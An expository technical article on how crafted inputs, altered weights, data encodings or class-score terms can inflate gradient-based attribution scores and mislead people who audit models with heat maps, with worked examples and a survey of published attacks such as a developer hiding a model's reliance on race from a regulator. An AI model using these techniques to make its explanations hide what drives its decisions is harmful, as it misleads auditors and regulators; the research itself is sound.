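# How crafted inputs inflate gradient-based importance scores, and how far this can be detected

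## Gradient-based importance scores and what an attacker can change

An attribution method scores each part of a single input to a neural network, such as a pixel in an image or a word in a sentence, by how much it mattered to one output. Together, these attribution scores form an attribution map, which software often draws as a heat map over the image or text. Developers use these maps to debug models, and auditors use them to check what a system's decisions are based on. Many common methods derive the scores from gradients, which measure how steeply the output rises or falls as each part of the input changes.

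Gradient-based attribution maps are easy to disturb. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani and Abid (2017) altered images too slightly for people to notice. The network's labels stayed the same, but the attribution maps became very different. An attacker may be able to use such changes to raise the scores of chosen features and mislead whoever relies on the map.

### The class score and its gradient

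An image classifier takes as input a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, the pixel intensities. For each class $c$ it computes a class score $S_c(x)$, and it predicts the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the score before that step, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

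The network is differentiable at almost every input, so the score has a slope in each direction there. The slope for feature $i$, written $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score changes when only that feature changes a little. The gradient is the list of all $d$ slopes.

The case for treating slopes as importance comes from linear models. If $S_c(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + b$, the size of the weight $w_i$ is a natural measure of how much pixel $i$ counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given input $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

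$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + \nabla S_c(x_0) \cdot (x - x_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla S_c(x_0)$ plays the role of the weights in a linear model. This linear approximation holds only near $x_0$, and the gradient may be quite different a short distance away.

### From gradients to scores

Gradient saliency, the simplest method, scores a feature by the absolute size of its slope:

$$\text{saliency}_i(x) = \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|.$$

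A colour pixel consists of three numbers, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest of their three scores for the pixel. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches this method.

The best-known weakness of gradient saliency is saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient saliency gives no importance to the function's only variable.

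Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's own value:

$$\text{score}_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpreted the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. In a linear model, the product is $w_i x_i$, which is what the feature adds to the output. However, a feature with the value zero always gets an importance score of zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, pointed out that if black is encoded as 0, a black ball on a white background will never be highlighted, even when the classifier correctly recognises it.

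Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by collecting slopes along a whole path instead of at one point. The path is the straight line from a baseline input $x'$, an "empty" input such as a black image, to the actual input $x$. With $F$ for the output under study,

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

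In the saturated example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full rise in the output.

That agreement is an instance of completeness, the property that the signed scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline input:

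$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

The proof uses the chain rule, by which $F$ changes along the path at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \partial F / \partial x_i$. Integrating this rate over the path gives the total change in $F$, and splitting the sum by feature gives the individual scores. In practice, a sum over steps approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the true value, and they advised developers to check the total of the scores against the change in $F$ and add steps if it is off.

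Gradient saliency lacks this property. Gradient times input has it only in special cases, with an all-zero baseline input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) limits those cases to linear models, which is slightly too strict. A ReLU network without constant (bias) terms also qualifies, because doubling its input doubles its output.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. From the baseline input $(0, 0)$, each feature scores ½. From $(1, 0)$, the scores are 0 and 1. Both sets of scores are correct and add up to the right total, but one compares the input with having neither feature, and the other compares it with having only the first feature.

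The word "baseline" needs care, because people who look for manipulated maps also use it for clean data. A baseline input is part of the formula for the score, and integrated gradients cannot run without one. Reference data are clean inputs, or the unaltered original of a suspect input, against which someone compares a finished map. They play no part in computing the score. A hospital could use a black image as the baseline input for every scan it processes and still have no reference data at all. (Some authors, Sarpong and Commey among them, call the baseline input a "reference", which adds to the confusion.)

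SmoothGrad starts from the observation that raw gradient maps look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image a tiny distance in a random direction. To a human the picture stayed the same, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel swung sharply. They concluded that a local average is more informative than the gradient at any one point, and so they averaged the maps of $n$ noisy copies:

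$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the image's value range worked well for them, and using more than 50 copies made little further difference. With enough copies, the average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the mean output over noisy inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that this is no longer true if one takes absolute values before averaging, as some implementations do. This difference also matters when smoothing is used to protect against manipulation.

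Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes gradients at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. It uses them to weight that layer's grids of activations, adds the weighted grids together, and keeps the positive part of the sum as a coarse heat map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) passes the output back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that its basic rule reduces to gradient times input for networks with piecewise linear units.

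### Words as features

A word can't be increased slightly like a number, so a language model's output has no gradient with respect to the word itself. But the model first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers. The output is differentiable with respect to those numbers, so an attribution method can score each one and combine the results into one score per token. When the model writes a text, each new token is a separate output with its own set of scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, warn that noise can build up over these steps.

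The choice of baseline input is less obvious for text than for images. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists all-zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens and the average embedding among the options, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

A recent method shows how these scores can do more than explain. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, wanted to steer language models away from false or toxic answers without retraining them. For a prompt $x$ with one preferred and one dispreferred answer, they take as the output

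$$f(x) = \log P(y_{\text{pos}} \mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{neg}} \mid x),$$

apply integrated gradients to the token embeddings, and sum over each embedding. A token with a positive score pushes the model towards the preferred answer and a token with a negative score pushes it away. The method picks the top three tokens on each side, blanks them out, and records how the model's internal activations shift. From those shifts it builds a vector that it adds to the activations whenever the model runs. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, this raised the accuracy of the model Llama-3.1-8B by 13.22%. The experiments on language models used only five integration steps, well below the usual 20 to 300, so the scores may satisfy completeness only roughly.

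### How small is a small change?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter what a network does with it. The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that changes too small to see could switch a network's prediction.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why small changes to an input can change the output a lot. An attacker shifts each of $n$ features by $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average absolute value $m$, the output rises by $\varepsilon m n$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this effect grows with the number of features, which is large for images.

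Researchers usually limit the perturbation $\delta$ in one of two ways. The limit on the largest change per pixel is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

It has a practical rationale: images with 8 bits per pixel discard anything finer than 1/255 of the value range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to differences below that. The limit on Euclidean length is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2} \le \varepsilon,$$

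and it allows either tiny changes everywhere or a large change in a few places. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Shifting each of them by 1/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.5. An attacker could spend the same length on driving just two of those numbers from one end of their range to the other. Equal values of $\varepsilon$ under the two limits therefore mean very different things, and one cannot compare experiments by that number alone.

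Both limits are meant to approximate what a person would not notice, but they hardly work for text, where the attacker misspells a word, changes the punctuation or swaps in another word. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) introduced ExplainFooler, an algorithm that searches for small edits like these that move the attribution map as far as possible from the original.

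### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, a survey, write the basic attack on explanations as a change from $x$ to $x'$ such that

$$g(f, x) \neq g(f, x') \quad \text{while} \quad f(x) \approx f(x'),$$

where $f$ is the model and $g$ the attribution method. Four questions make this concrete: what the attacker controls, what the attacker knows, what has to stay the same, and who or what reads the scores.

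The attacker here controls only the input. The operator controls the weights, the training data, the attribution method and the baseline input. Baniecki and Biecek also cover attackers who poison the training data, fine-tune the model or plant a backdoor, but those attackers can corrupt the maps of unmodified inputs, which is a different problem. The baseline input needs the same protection as the weights, because Sundararajan and colleagues warned that using an adversarial example as the baseline can leave artefacts in the scores.

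Attackers differ in how much they know. An attacker with the weights and the details of the attribution method can calculate how the scores respond to every pixel. An attacker without the weights may still be able to get gradients. *SoK* (2026), a review of 25 studies of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, points out that a service can keep its parameters secret and still reveal gradients through the explanations it publishes. Those studies are about stealing models and private data, but an attacker trying to inflate scores could use the same gradients. An adaptive attacker also knows which detector the operator runs and designs the input to get past it, which makes the attack much harder to defend against.

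The attacker usually has to keep the predicted class the same. A crafted input that does this while changing the importance map is a label-preserving attack. Keeping the class is a weaker requirement than $f(x) \approx f(x')$, because the class score can rise considerably without changing the class. Under integrated gradients, the sum of the importance scores then rises too. A dual attack changes the predicted class and also controls the map, for instance so that a wrong answer comes with a reassuring explanation. In both cases, the input should look ordinary to anyone who sees it.

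What counts as a successful attack depends on who reads the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and suggested that specialists might use the maps to build trust in the network and to decide borderline cases. To fool such a specialist, the attacker needs a map that looks medically plausible. Vadillo (2021) similarly argues in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* that the right attack depends on the user's expertise and the explanation's purpose. An auditor may instead be looking for signs that a model relies on a feature it should ignore. Display choices affect what both readers see. A few pixels often have far higher gradients than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues found that without a cap on these values, the map can come out almost entirely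 black.

A filter that automatically removes every word above a certain score would act on an inflated score, however implausible, without anyone looking at the map. Nguyen and colleagues' steering method also uses scores automatically, picking three tokens by rank alone. An attacker has little opportunity to exploit this, though, because the method computes its scores once, on 50 examples per dataset, and never on the prompts that users type in later. The attacker would have to get a crafted text into those examples.

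## What it means for a score to be inflated

A feature's score is inflated if it is higher for a crafted input $\tilde{x}$ than for the original input $x$, when the model, the attribution method and the output under study stay the same. "Higher" can refer to the score's size, its share of the total or its rank, and a crafted input may raise one of these without the others.

### Size, share and rank

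Write $A_i(x)$ for the attribution score of feature $i$. Raw inflation is a rise in its unnormalised size, $|A_i(x)|$. Share inflation is a rise in the feature's fraction of the total absolute score,

$$p_i(x) = \frac{|A_i(x)|}{T(x)}, \qquad T(x) = \sum_j |A_j(x)|.$$

A rise in rank means that the feature overtakes others when one sorts them by $|A_i(x)|$.

Size and share are linked by a simple identity:

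$$\frac{p_i(\tilde{x})}{p_i(x)} = \frac{|A_i(\tilde{x})| \,/\, |A_i(x)|}{T(\tilde{x}) \,/\, T(x)}.$$

So a feature's share grows only if its score grows by a larger factor than the total does.

Which measure matters depends on how the scores are used. A filter that removes every word scoring above a fixed cutoff is affected by raw size. Software that stretches each heat map over the full colour range draws the same picture if every score doubles, so an attacker who wants to mislead a viewer must change the scores' relative sizes. A program that picks the top three tokens is affected only by rank.

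Ghorbani and Abid divided each score by the sum of all scores before attacking them, because a change in absolute size alone might not change the ranking. Their targeted attack searches for the input that maximises the share of the total score within a chosen image region. However, their main measures of success compare rankings, using the rank correlation between the maps before and after the attack and the overlap between their $k$ highest-scoring pixels.

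### Example A: both gradients grow

Consider a model with two features, $a$ and $b$, and the output $\sigma(3a + b)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid function. The model predicts "yes" when the output is above ½. By the chain rule, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = 3\,\sigma'(u), \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial b} = \sigma'(u), \qquad \sigma'(u) = \sigma(u)\,(1 - \sigma(u)), \qquad u = 3a + b.$$

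The original input is $(1, 1)$, so $u = 4$. The output is 0.982, $\sigma'(4)$ is 0.0177, and the slopes are 0.053 for $a$ and 0.018 for $b$. The attacker moves the input to $(0.75, 0.75)$, so $u = 3$. The output falls to 0.953 and the class stays "yes". But $\sigma'(3)$ is 0.0452, so the slopes rise to 0.136 and 0.045, about 2.6 times their original values.

The shares haven't changed at all. Feature $a$ has 75% of the total before and after, and $b$ has 25%, because the common factor $\sigma'(u)$ cancels. This is raw inflation with no share inflation and no change in rank. (A shift of 0.25 per feature is large, but in a model with thousands of features a tiny shift in each could move $u$ just as far.)

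The crafted input that inflates gradient saliency slightly lowers the integrated gradients scores. With a baseline input of $(0, 0)$, these scores must add up to the output minus ½, and the method divides this amount 3 to 1 between the features. The scores fall from 0.362 and 0.121 to 0.339 and 0.113, or by 6%.

Example A belongs to a family that Ghorbani and Abid analyse, in which a single nonlinear function $g$ acts on a weighted sum, $S = g(w^\top x)$. They call it the simplest model open to attacks on its explanations. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score of every feature by the same fraction,

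$$\frac{w^\top \delta \; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}.$$

This fraction can be large when there are many features. But it is the same for every feature, so it disappears when they divide by the total, as they do in their experiments. Their simplest model is vulnerable only to raw inflation.

### Example B: one gradient appears from nowhere

Now let the output be $2a + 5\max(0, b - 1)$. Feature $b$ has no effect until it passes 1, and from then on its slope is 5. The original input is $(1, 0.99)$, the crafted one $(0.975, 1.01)$. The outputs are

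$$2 \cdot 1 + 5 \cdot 0 = 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \cdot 0.975 + 5 \cdot 0.01 = 1.95 + 0.05 = 2.$$

No feature has changed by more than 0.025, and the output is exactly the same, but the slope for $b$ has risen from 0 to 5. Feature $b$'s share of the gradient has gone from 0 to 5/7, or 71%, which makes it the top feature. Feature $a$'s share has dropped from 100% to 29%, although its score is still 2.

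Integrated gradients with a baseline input of $(0, 0)$ hardly reacts. The path to the crafted input is $(0.975\alpha, 1.01\alpha)$ for $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Along it, the slope for $a$ is always 2, which gives a score of $0.975 \cdot 2 = 1.95$. The slope for $b$ is 0 until $1.01\alpha$ reaches 1, at $\alpha \approx 0.990$, and 5 on the remaining stretch of about 0.0099. Its score is

$$1.01 \cdot 5 \cdot \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.01}\right) = 5 \cdot 0.01 = 0.05,$$

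which is 2.5% of the total. An operator would see $b$ as the dominant feature with one method and as almost irrelevant with the other.

A feature's share of the total score can also rise while its own score stays the same. Suppose the output is $2\min(a, 1) + b$ and an attacker moves the input from $(0.99, 1)$ to $(1.01, 0.98)$. The output stays at 2.98 and the slope for $b$ stays at 1, but the slope for $a$ drops from 2 to 0, which raises $b$'s share from a third to 100%.

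| Output function | Output | Slope for $b$ | Share of $b$ | Rank of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma(3a + b)$ (Example A) | 0.982 → 0.953 | 0.018 → 0.045 | 25% → 25% | 2 → 2 |
| $2a + 5\max(0, b - 1)$ (Example B) | 2 → 2 | 0 → 5 | 0% → 71% | 2 → 1 |
| $2\min(a, 1) + b$ | 2.98 → 2.98 | 1 → 1 | 33% → 100% | 2 → 1 |

With more than two features, a feature's rank and share can move in opposite directions. Suppose one feature has 50% of the total, a second has 30%, and four others have 5% each. If the attack changes these shares to 24%, 28%, and 12% for each of the other four, the second feature rises to first place although its share falls.

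### What completeness restricts

Integrated gradients performed well in both examples, partly because of completeness. If the attacker leaves the output unchanged, the sum of the signed scores also stays the same, so any rise in one score must be offset by an equal fall in the sum of the others. In Example B, $b$'s score rose by 0.05 and $a$'s fell from 2 to 1.95.

If no score is negative, completeness also caps each score at the total. But scores can be negative, and then there is no cap. Take the linear output $a + 20b - 20c$, with an all-zero baseline input. At $(1, 0, 0)$ the output is 1 and the integrated gradients are 1, 0 and 0. At $(1, 0.1, 0.1)$ the output is still 1, but the scores are now

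$$1, \qquad 20 \cdot 0.1 = 2, \qquad -20 \cdot 0.1 = -2.$$

Their sum is 1, as completeness requires. Yet $b$'s score has gone from nothing to twice the whole output, and its share from 0 to 40%. In general, completeness sets a floor under the total absolute score and no ceiling:

$$\sum_i |\text{IG}_i(x)| \ge |F(x) - F(x')|.$$

Anyone who takes absolute values before normalising, as Ghorbani and Abid do, also throws away the signs by which the scores offset each other.

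This example reverses the usual ranking of the two methods. Gradient saliency gives 1, 20 and 20 at both inputs, because the slopes of a linear model never change. Ghorbani and Abid's conclusion that attacks on explanations need some nonlinearity holds only for methods that use the slope alone. Integrated gradients also multiplies by the distance from the baseline input, which an attacker can change directly. In a linear model, a score can't change by more than the weight times the change in the feature.

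Completeness also doesn't constrain the total score of a smaller group of features. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define a stricter family of properties called Sensitivity-$n$, which requires the scores of every set of $n$ features to add up to the drop in the output when those features are set to zero. With an all-zero baseline input, completeness is the case where $n$ is the number of all features. They prove that the methods they compare, including integrated gradients and gradient times input, satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. The earlier example of $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ violates Sensitivity-1 because each feature scores ½, but setting either one alone to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

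### Is an inflated score false?

In Example B, the slope of 5 is correct, since raising $b$ from 1.01 to 1.02 raises the output by 0.05. One can therefore object, as Ghorbani and Abid themselves do, that nothing has been falsified. Gradient saliency measures the network's sensitivity at a particular input, and the measurement is correct at both the original input and the perturbed one. They attribute the fragility to the network.

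Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, go further and list "XAI methods can be wrong" among the misconceptions in explainable AI research. They argue that an explanation has to be simple, so it can only describe some aspects of a complex model, and an attack does not change which aspect a method describes. They still take the attacks seriously, as evidence that the methods' output is very hard to interpret and that people should combine several kinds of explanation.

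The opposing view is that a score should measure what people want to know, which is how much a feature contributed to the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues define this contribution relative to a baseline input. They require a feature to get a non-zero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different predictions. Plain gradients break this rule even without an attacker, because of saturation. As a measure of contribution, the 71% in Example B is wrong, since $b$ supplied 0.05 of an output of 2.

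Ancona and colleagues use a forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, to show how much the two standards can differ. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the slopes, which favour $x_2$ by almost ten to one. But if the investments were \$100,000 in $x_1$ and \$1,000 in $x_2$, then $x_1$ contributed \$105,000 to the final capital and $x_2$ only \$10,000. Both rankings are right for different questions, but they argue that people usually want an explanation to rank inputs by contribution.

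*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that no attribution map can satisfy both the sensitivity and completeness standards in general. Its version of sensitivity applies to piecewise-linear models and requires the map to stay the same within any region where the model is one linear function. This conflicts with completeness because a linear function of $d$ features has $d + 1$ parameters, the weights and a constant, while a map has only $d$ numbers.

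Their example is a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. The slopes are the same at $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(4, 4)$, 3 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. Integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$ gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 2.5 and 3.5 at the first point, and 10 and 6 at the second. At $(1.5, 1.5)$, $x_2$ gets the higher score even though the output is less sensitive to it there, because $x_2$ has the larger slope along the first two-thirds of the path.

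Srinivas and Fleuret propose to score the network's bias terms as well. For a ReLU network with biases $\beta$,

$$F(x) = \nabla_x F \cdot x + \nabla_\beta F \cdot \beta.$$

Applying this to Example B shows where the extra importance comes from. At the crafted input, gradient times input gives $a$ a score of 1.95 and $b$ a score of $5 \cdot 1.01 = 5.05$, which add up to 7 although the output is 2. The bias of −1 inside the ReLU also has a slope of 5, so it contributes −5, which brings the total to 2. At the original input, the bias contributed zero. Crossing the threshold switches on both the bias term and the score for $b$, which nearly cancel, but an ordinary map shows only the score for $b$.

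Whether an inflated score misleads someone depends on what they conclude from it. *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) argues that explanations need to be stable to the extent that they are supposed to reveal real patterns in the world, and that stability may matter less to someone who only wants to debug the current model. A developer who asks how Example B's model reacts near $(0.975, 1.01)$ can use the slope of 5 if they remember that it drops to zero when $b$ is 0.01 lower. But if $b$ is a blood value that a laboratory measures to within 0.05, a doctor can't use the slope. Measurements have finite precision, as Hancox-Li points out, and here measurement error alone would determine whether $b$ is the most important feature or has no importance at all.

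Inflated scores can be true even under the contribution standard. In the linear example, $b$ contributed 2 to the output and $c$ contributed −2, so their inflated scores are true by the same definition that makes the gradient in Example B false. It is therefore cleaner to define inflation by comparison with the original input, without reference to truth. Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that a score is false, since methods often disagree without any attack. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

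### Changes to the model, the encoding and the class scores

Other manipulations produce similar-looking maps without a crafted input. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) distinguishes small perturbations of the input from perturbations of the model's parameters and from spurious factors. It links sensitivity to input perturbations with curvature. A defence that only checks inputs does not help if someone has tampered with the model.

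Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the weights. They fine-tuned three image classifiers on the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the attribution maps. In one version, the frame attack, the penalty pushed the maps to highlight the frame of the picture. Top-1 accuracy fell by about 2%. When the penalty used Grad-CAM maps, the frame attack succeeded, by their criterion, on 82% to 97% of 10,000 validation images, depending on the network. An input attack has to be computed for each image, but the altered model gives misleading maps for unmodified images. Their motivating example is a developer who finds that an income-prediction model relies on race and hides this from the regulator instead of fixing it.

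Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, merged a second, "facade" model into an unchanged language model. They trained the facade to make nearly uniform predictions but have very large gradients on stop words such as "the" and "of". In a sentiment classifier, the stop words' average share of the gradient-based score rose from 24% to 78%, and the top-scoring token was a stop word in 97% of sentences, up from 14%. The merged model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time.

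A function can have large gradients but almost no effect on a model's output. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(5000\,b)$ to an output changes it by at most 0.001, but changes its slope with respect to $b$ by up to 5. Integrated gradients averages away such a fast, shallow ripple. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the stop words' share under that method rose only from 21.4% to 21.8%, though it rose to 44% when they also fine-tuned the original model to have small gradients.

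Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed only how the data was encoded. They added a constant $m$ to every input and subtracted $w^\top m$ from the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. On handwritten digits, the original and modified networks had identical weights, outputs and gradients, but gradient times input gave different importance maps for the two, as did integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline.

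The same thing happens in Example B if one records $a$ as $a + 10$ and rewrites the model as $2(a - 10) + 5\max(0, b - 1)$. At the crafted input, the output and the slope for $a$ are both still 2. But if the baseline input stays at zero, the integrated gradients score of $a$ rises from 1.95 to 21.95. Completeness still holds, because the output at the baseline input is now −20. Moving the baseline input along with the data restores the original score. Kindermans and colleagues found that for images of digits, a black baseline, defined as the smallest pixel value in the data, worked for a uniform shift but failed when they added a checkerboard pattern instead. An attacker who controls only the input cannot inflate scores this way, because sending a shifted image to an unadjusted network changes what the network computes.

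The softmax creates a further weakness. Adding the same amount $t$ to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if $t$ depends on the input, but changes the slope of each class score by $\partial t / \partial x_i$. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that the gradient of a single class score is meaningless on its own.

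Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated this in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. In VGG19, a standard image classifier, they added up the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. Grad-CAM maps computed from these scores then highlighted the top left corner whatever the picture showed, while maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

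*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) reports that most methods in the Grad-CAM family use pre-softmax scores, and describes the choice as still open to debate. Example A shows the trade-off. Its output is the probability of "yes" in a two-class model with class scores $3a + b$ and 0. The first class score has a slope of 3 in $a$ and 1 in $b$ everywhere, so an operator who used it instead of the probability would see no inflation between $(1, 1)$ and $(0.75, 0.75)$. But adding $10b$ to both class scores would raise $b$'s share of the first score's gradient from 25% to 79% without changing any probability.

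An attacker who controls only the input can't add such a term. But training won't remove one that is already there, because it has no effect on the loss, and Lerma and Lucas think the problem could conceivably arise unintentionally. In a network with such a term, an input that made the term steeper could inflate the pre-softmax scores and leave the probabilities almost unchanged.

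## Why a small change can move the scores so far

A crafted input inflates gradient saliency if the model's gradient differs between the original input and the crafted one. How much the gradient can change over a short distance depends on the model's second derivatives.

### The first-order rule

The slope for feature $i$ changes from input to input. The second derivative

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j}$$

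is the rate at which it changes as feature $j$ moves, and the $d \times d$ table of these rates is the Hessian matrix $H$. Near a given input, one can treat each slope as roughly linear, just as gradient saliency treats the class score. A perturbation $\delta$ then changes the gradient by

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta.$$

In a linear model every second derivative is zero, so no perturbation can change gradient saliency. In a curved model, a perturbation of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ changes the gradient most when it lies along the eigenvector of the Hessian $H$ whose eigenvalue $\lambda$ is largest in absolute value. The gradient then changes by about $\varepsilon |\lambda|$.

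### One unit, many features

The one-unit model of Ghorbani and Abid, $S = g(w^\top x)$, shows why this change can be large when there are many features. Its gradient is $g'(u)\,w$ with $u = w^\top x$, so an attacker can only affect it through the single number $u$. If no feature may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the best the attacker can do is to move every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, or every feature against it. This shifts $u$ by

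$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

If the $d$ weights have equal size and the weight vector has length 1, each weight has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. The sizes then sum to $\sqrt{d}$, and $u$ moves by $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $u$ moves by 0.55 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers) and by 3.9 for one of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers). Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move $u$ by about 0.01 for either image size.

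Ghorbani and Abid justify fixing the length of the weight vector by citing weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. Goodfellow and colleagues instead fix the average weight, so the effect in their linear model grows with the number of features rather than with its square root.

Suppose $g$ is the sigmoid function and $u = 4$, so the output is 0.98. Lowering $u$ by 0.55 multiplies every slope by 1.7. Lowering it by 3.9 multiplies every slope by 14, and the output, now 0.53, still means "yes". The first-order rule gives factors of only 1.5 and 4.7 because it treats the second derivative as constant.

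Ghorbani and Abid found ImageNet images easier to attack than the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, as this calculation would suggest. But they used a different network for each dataset, so image size may not be the only reason.

The one-unit model explains only raw inflation. If $g$ is strictly increasing, it also can't explain inflation that leaves the output exactly unchanged, because the output determines $u$, which determines the slopes. For the sigmoid, the slopes share the factor $p(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the output, so the 14-fold rise was possible only because the probability could fall from 0.98 to 0.53.

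Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, define stability so that multiplying all scores by the same positive factor doesn't count as a change. This model is perfectly stable by their definition, but Ghorbani and Abid call it the simplest model open to attack. The two groups disagree about whether inflating the raw scores matters.

Integrated gradients also has a simple form in this model. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, write it as

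$$\text{IG}_i(x) = \big[g(w^\top x) - g(w^\top x')\big] \, \frac{(x_i - x'_i)\, w_i}{w^\top (x - x')}.$$

The function $g$ affects the scores only through a factor common to all features. The shares therefore depend only on the products $(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i$, as in a linear model, so the attacker can change the shares only by changing the features' distances from the baseline input.

Bhusal and colleagues also bound how far each map can move. With $M_1$ and $M_2$ for the largest absolute values of $g'$ and $g''$, the bounds are

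$$M_2 \|w\|^2 \|\delta\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Big(M_1 \|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2} M_2 \|w\|^2 \|x - x'\|\Big) \|\delta\|$$

for gradient saliency and integrated gradients respectively. In a linear model $M_2$ is zero, but the term with $M_1$ remains, because integrated gradients multiplies by a distance that the attacker can alter. The factor of ½ arises because points on the path move only half as far, on average, as the input does.

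The distance $\|x - x'\|$ is large for images. For example, a mid-grey image with 150,528 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 is 194 away from a black baseline. This makes the bound loose, but it doesn't make the method easy to attack. Ghorbani and Abid found integrated gradients the hardest to manipulate of the three methods they tested.

### Two units are enough to change the shares

With two units, $S = v_1\, g(w_1^\top x) + v_2\, g(w_2^\top x)$, the gradient is a mixture of two weight patterns:

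$$\nabla S = v_1\, g'(u_1)\, w_1 + v_2\, g'(u_2)\, w_2.$$

If the patterns differ, the attacker can change the shares by changing the mixture. Share inflation therefore needs at least two units for gradient saliency, counting a linear term, such as $2a$ in Example B, as one unit. With two units, the attacker can also keep the output constant by raising one unit's contribution while lowering the other's.

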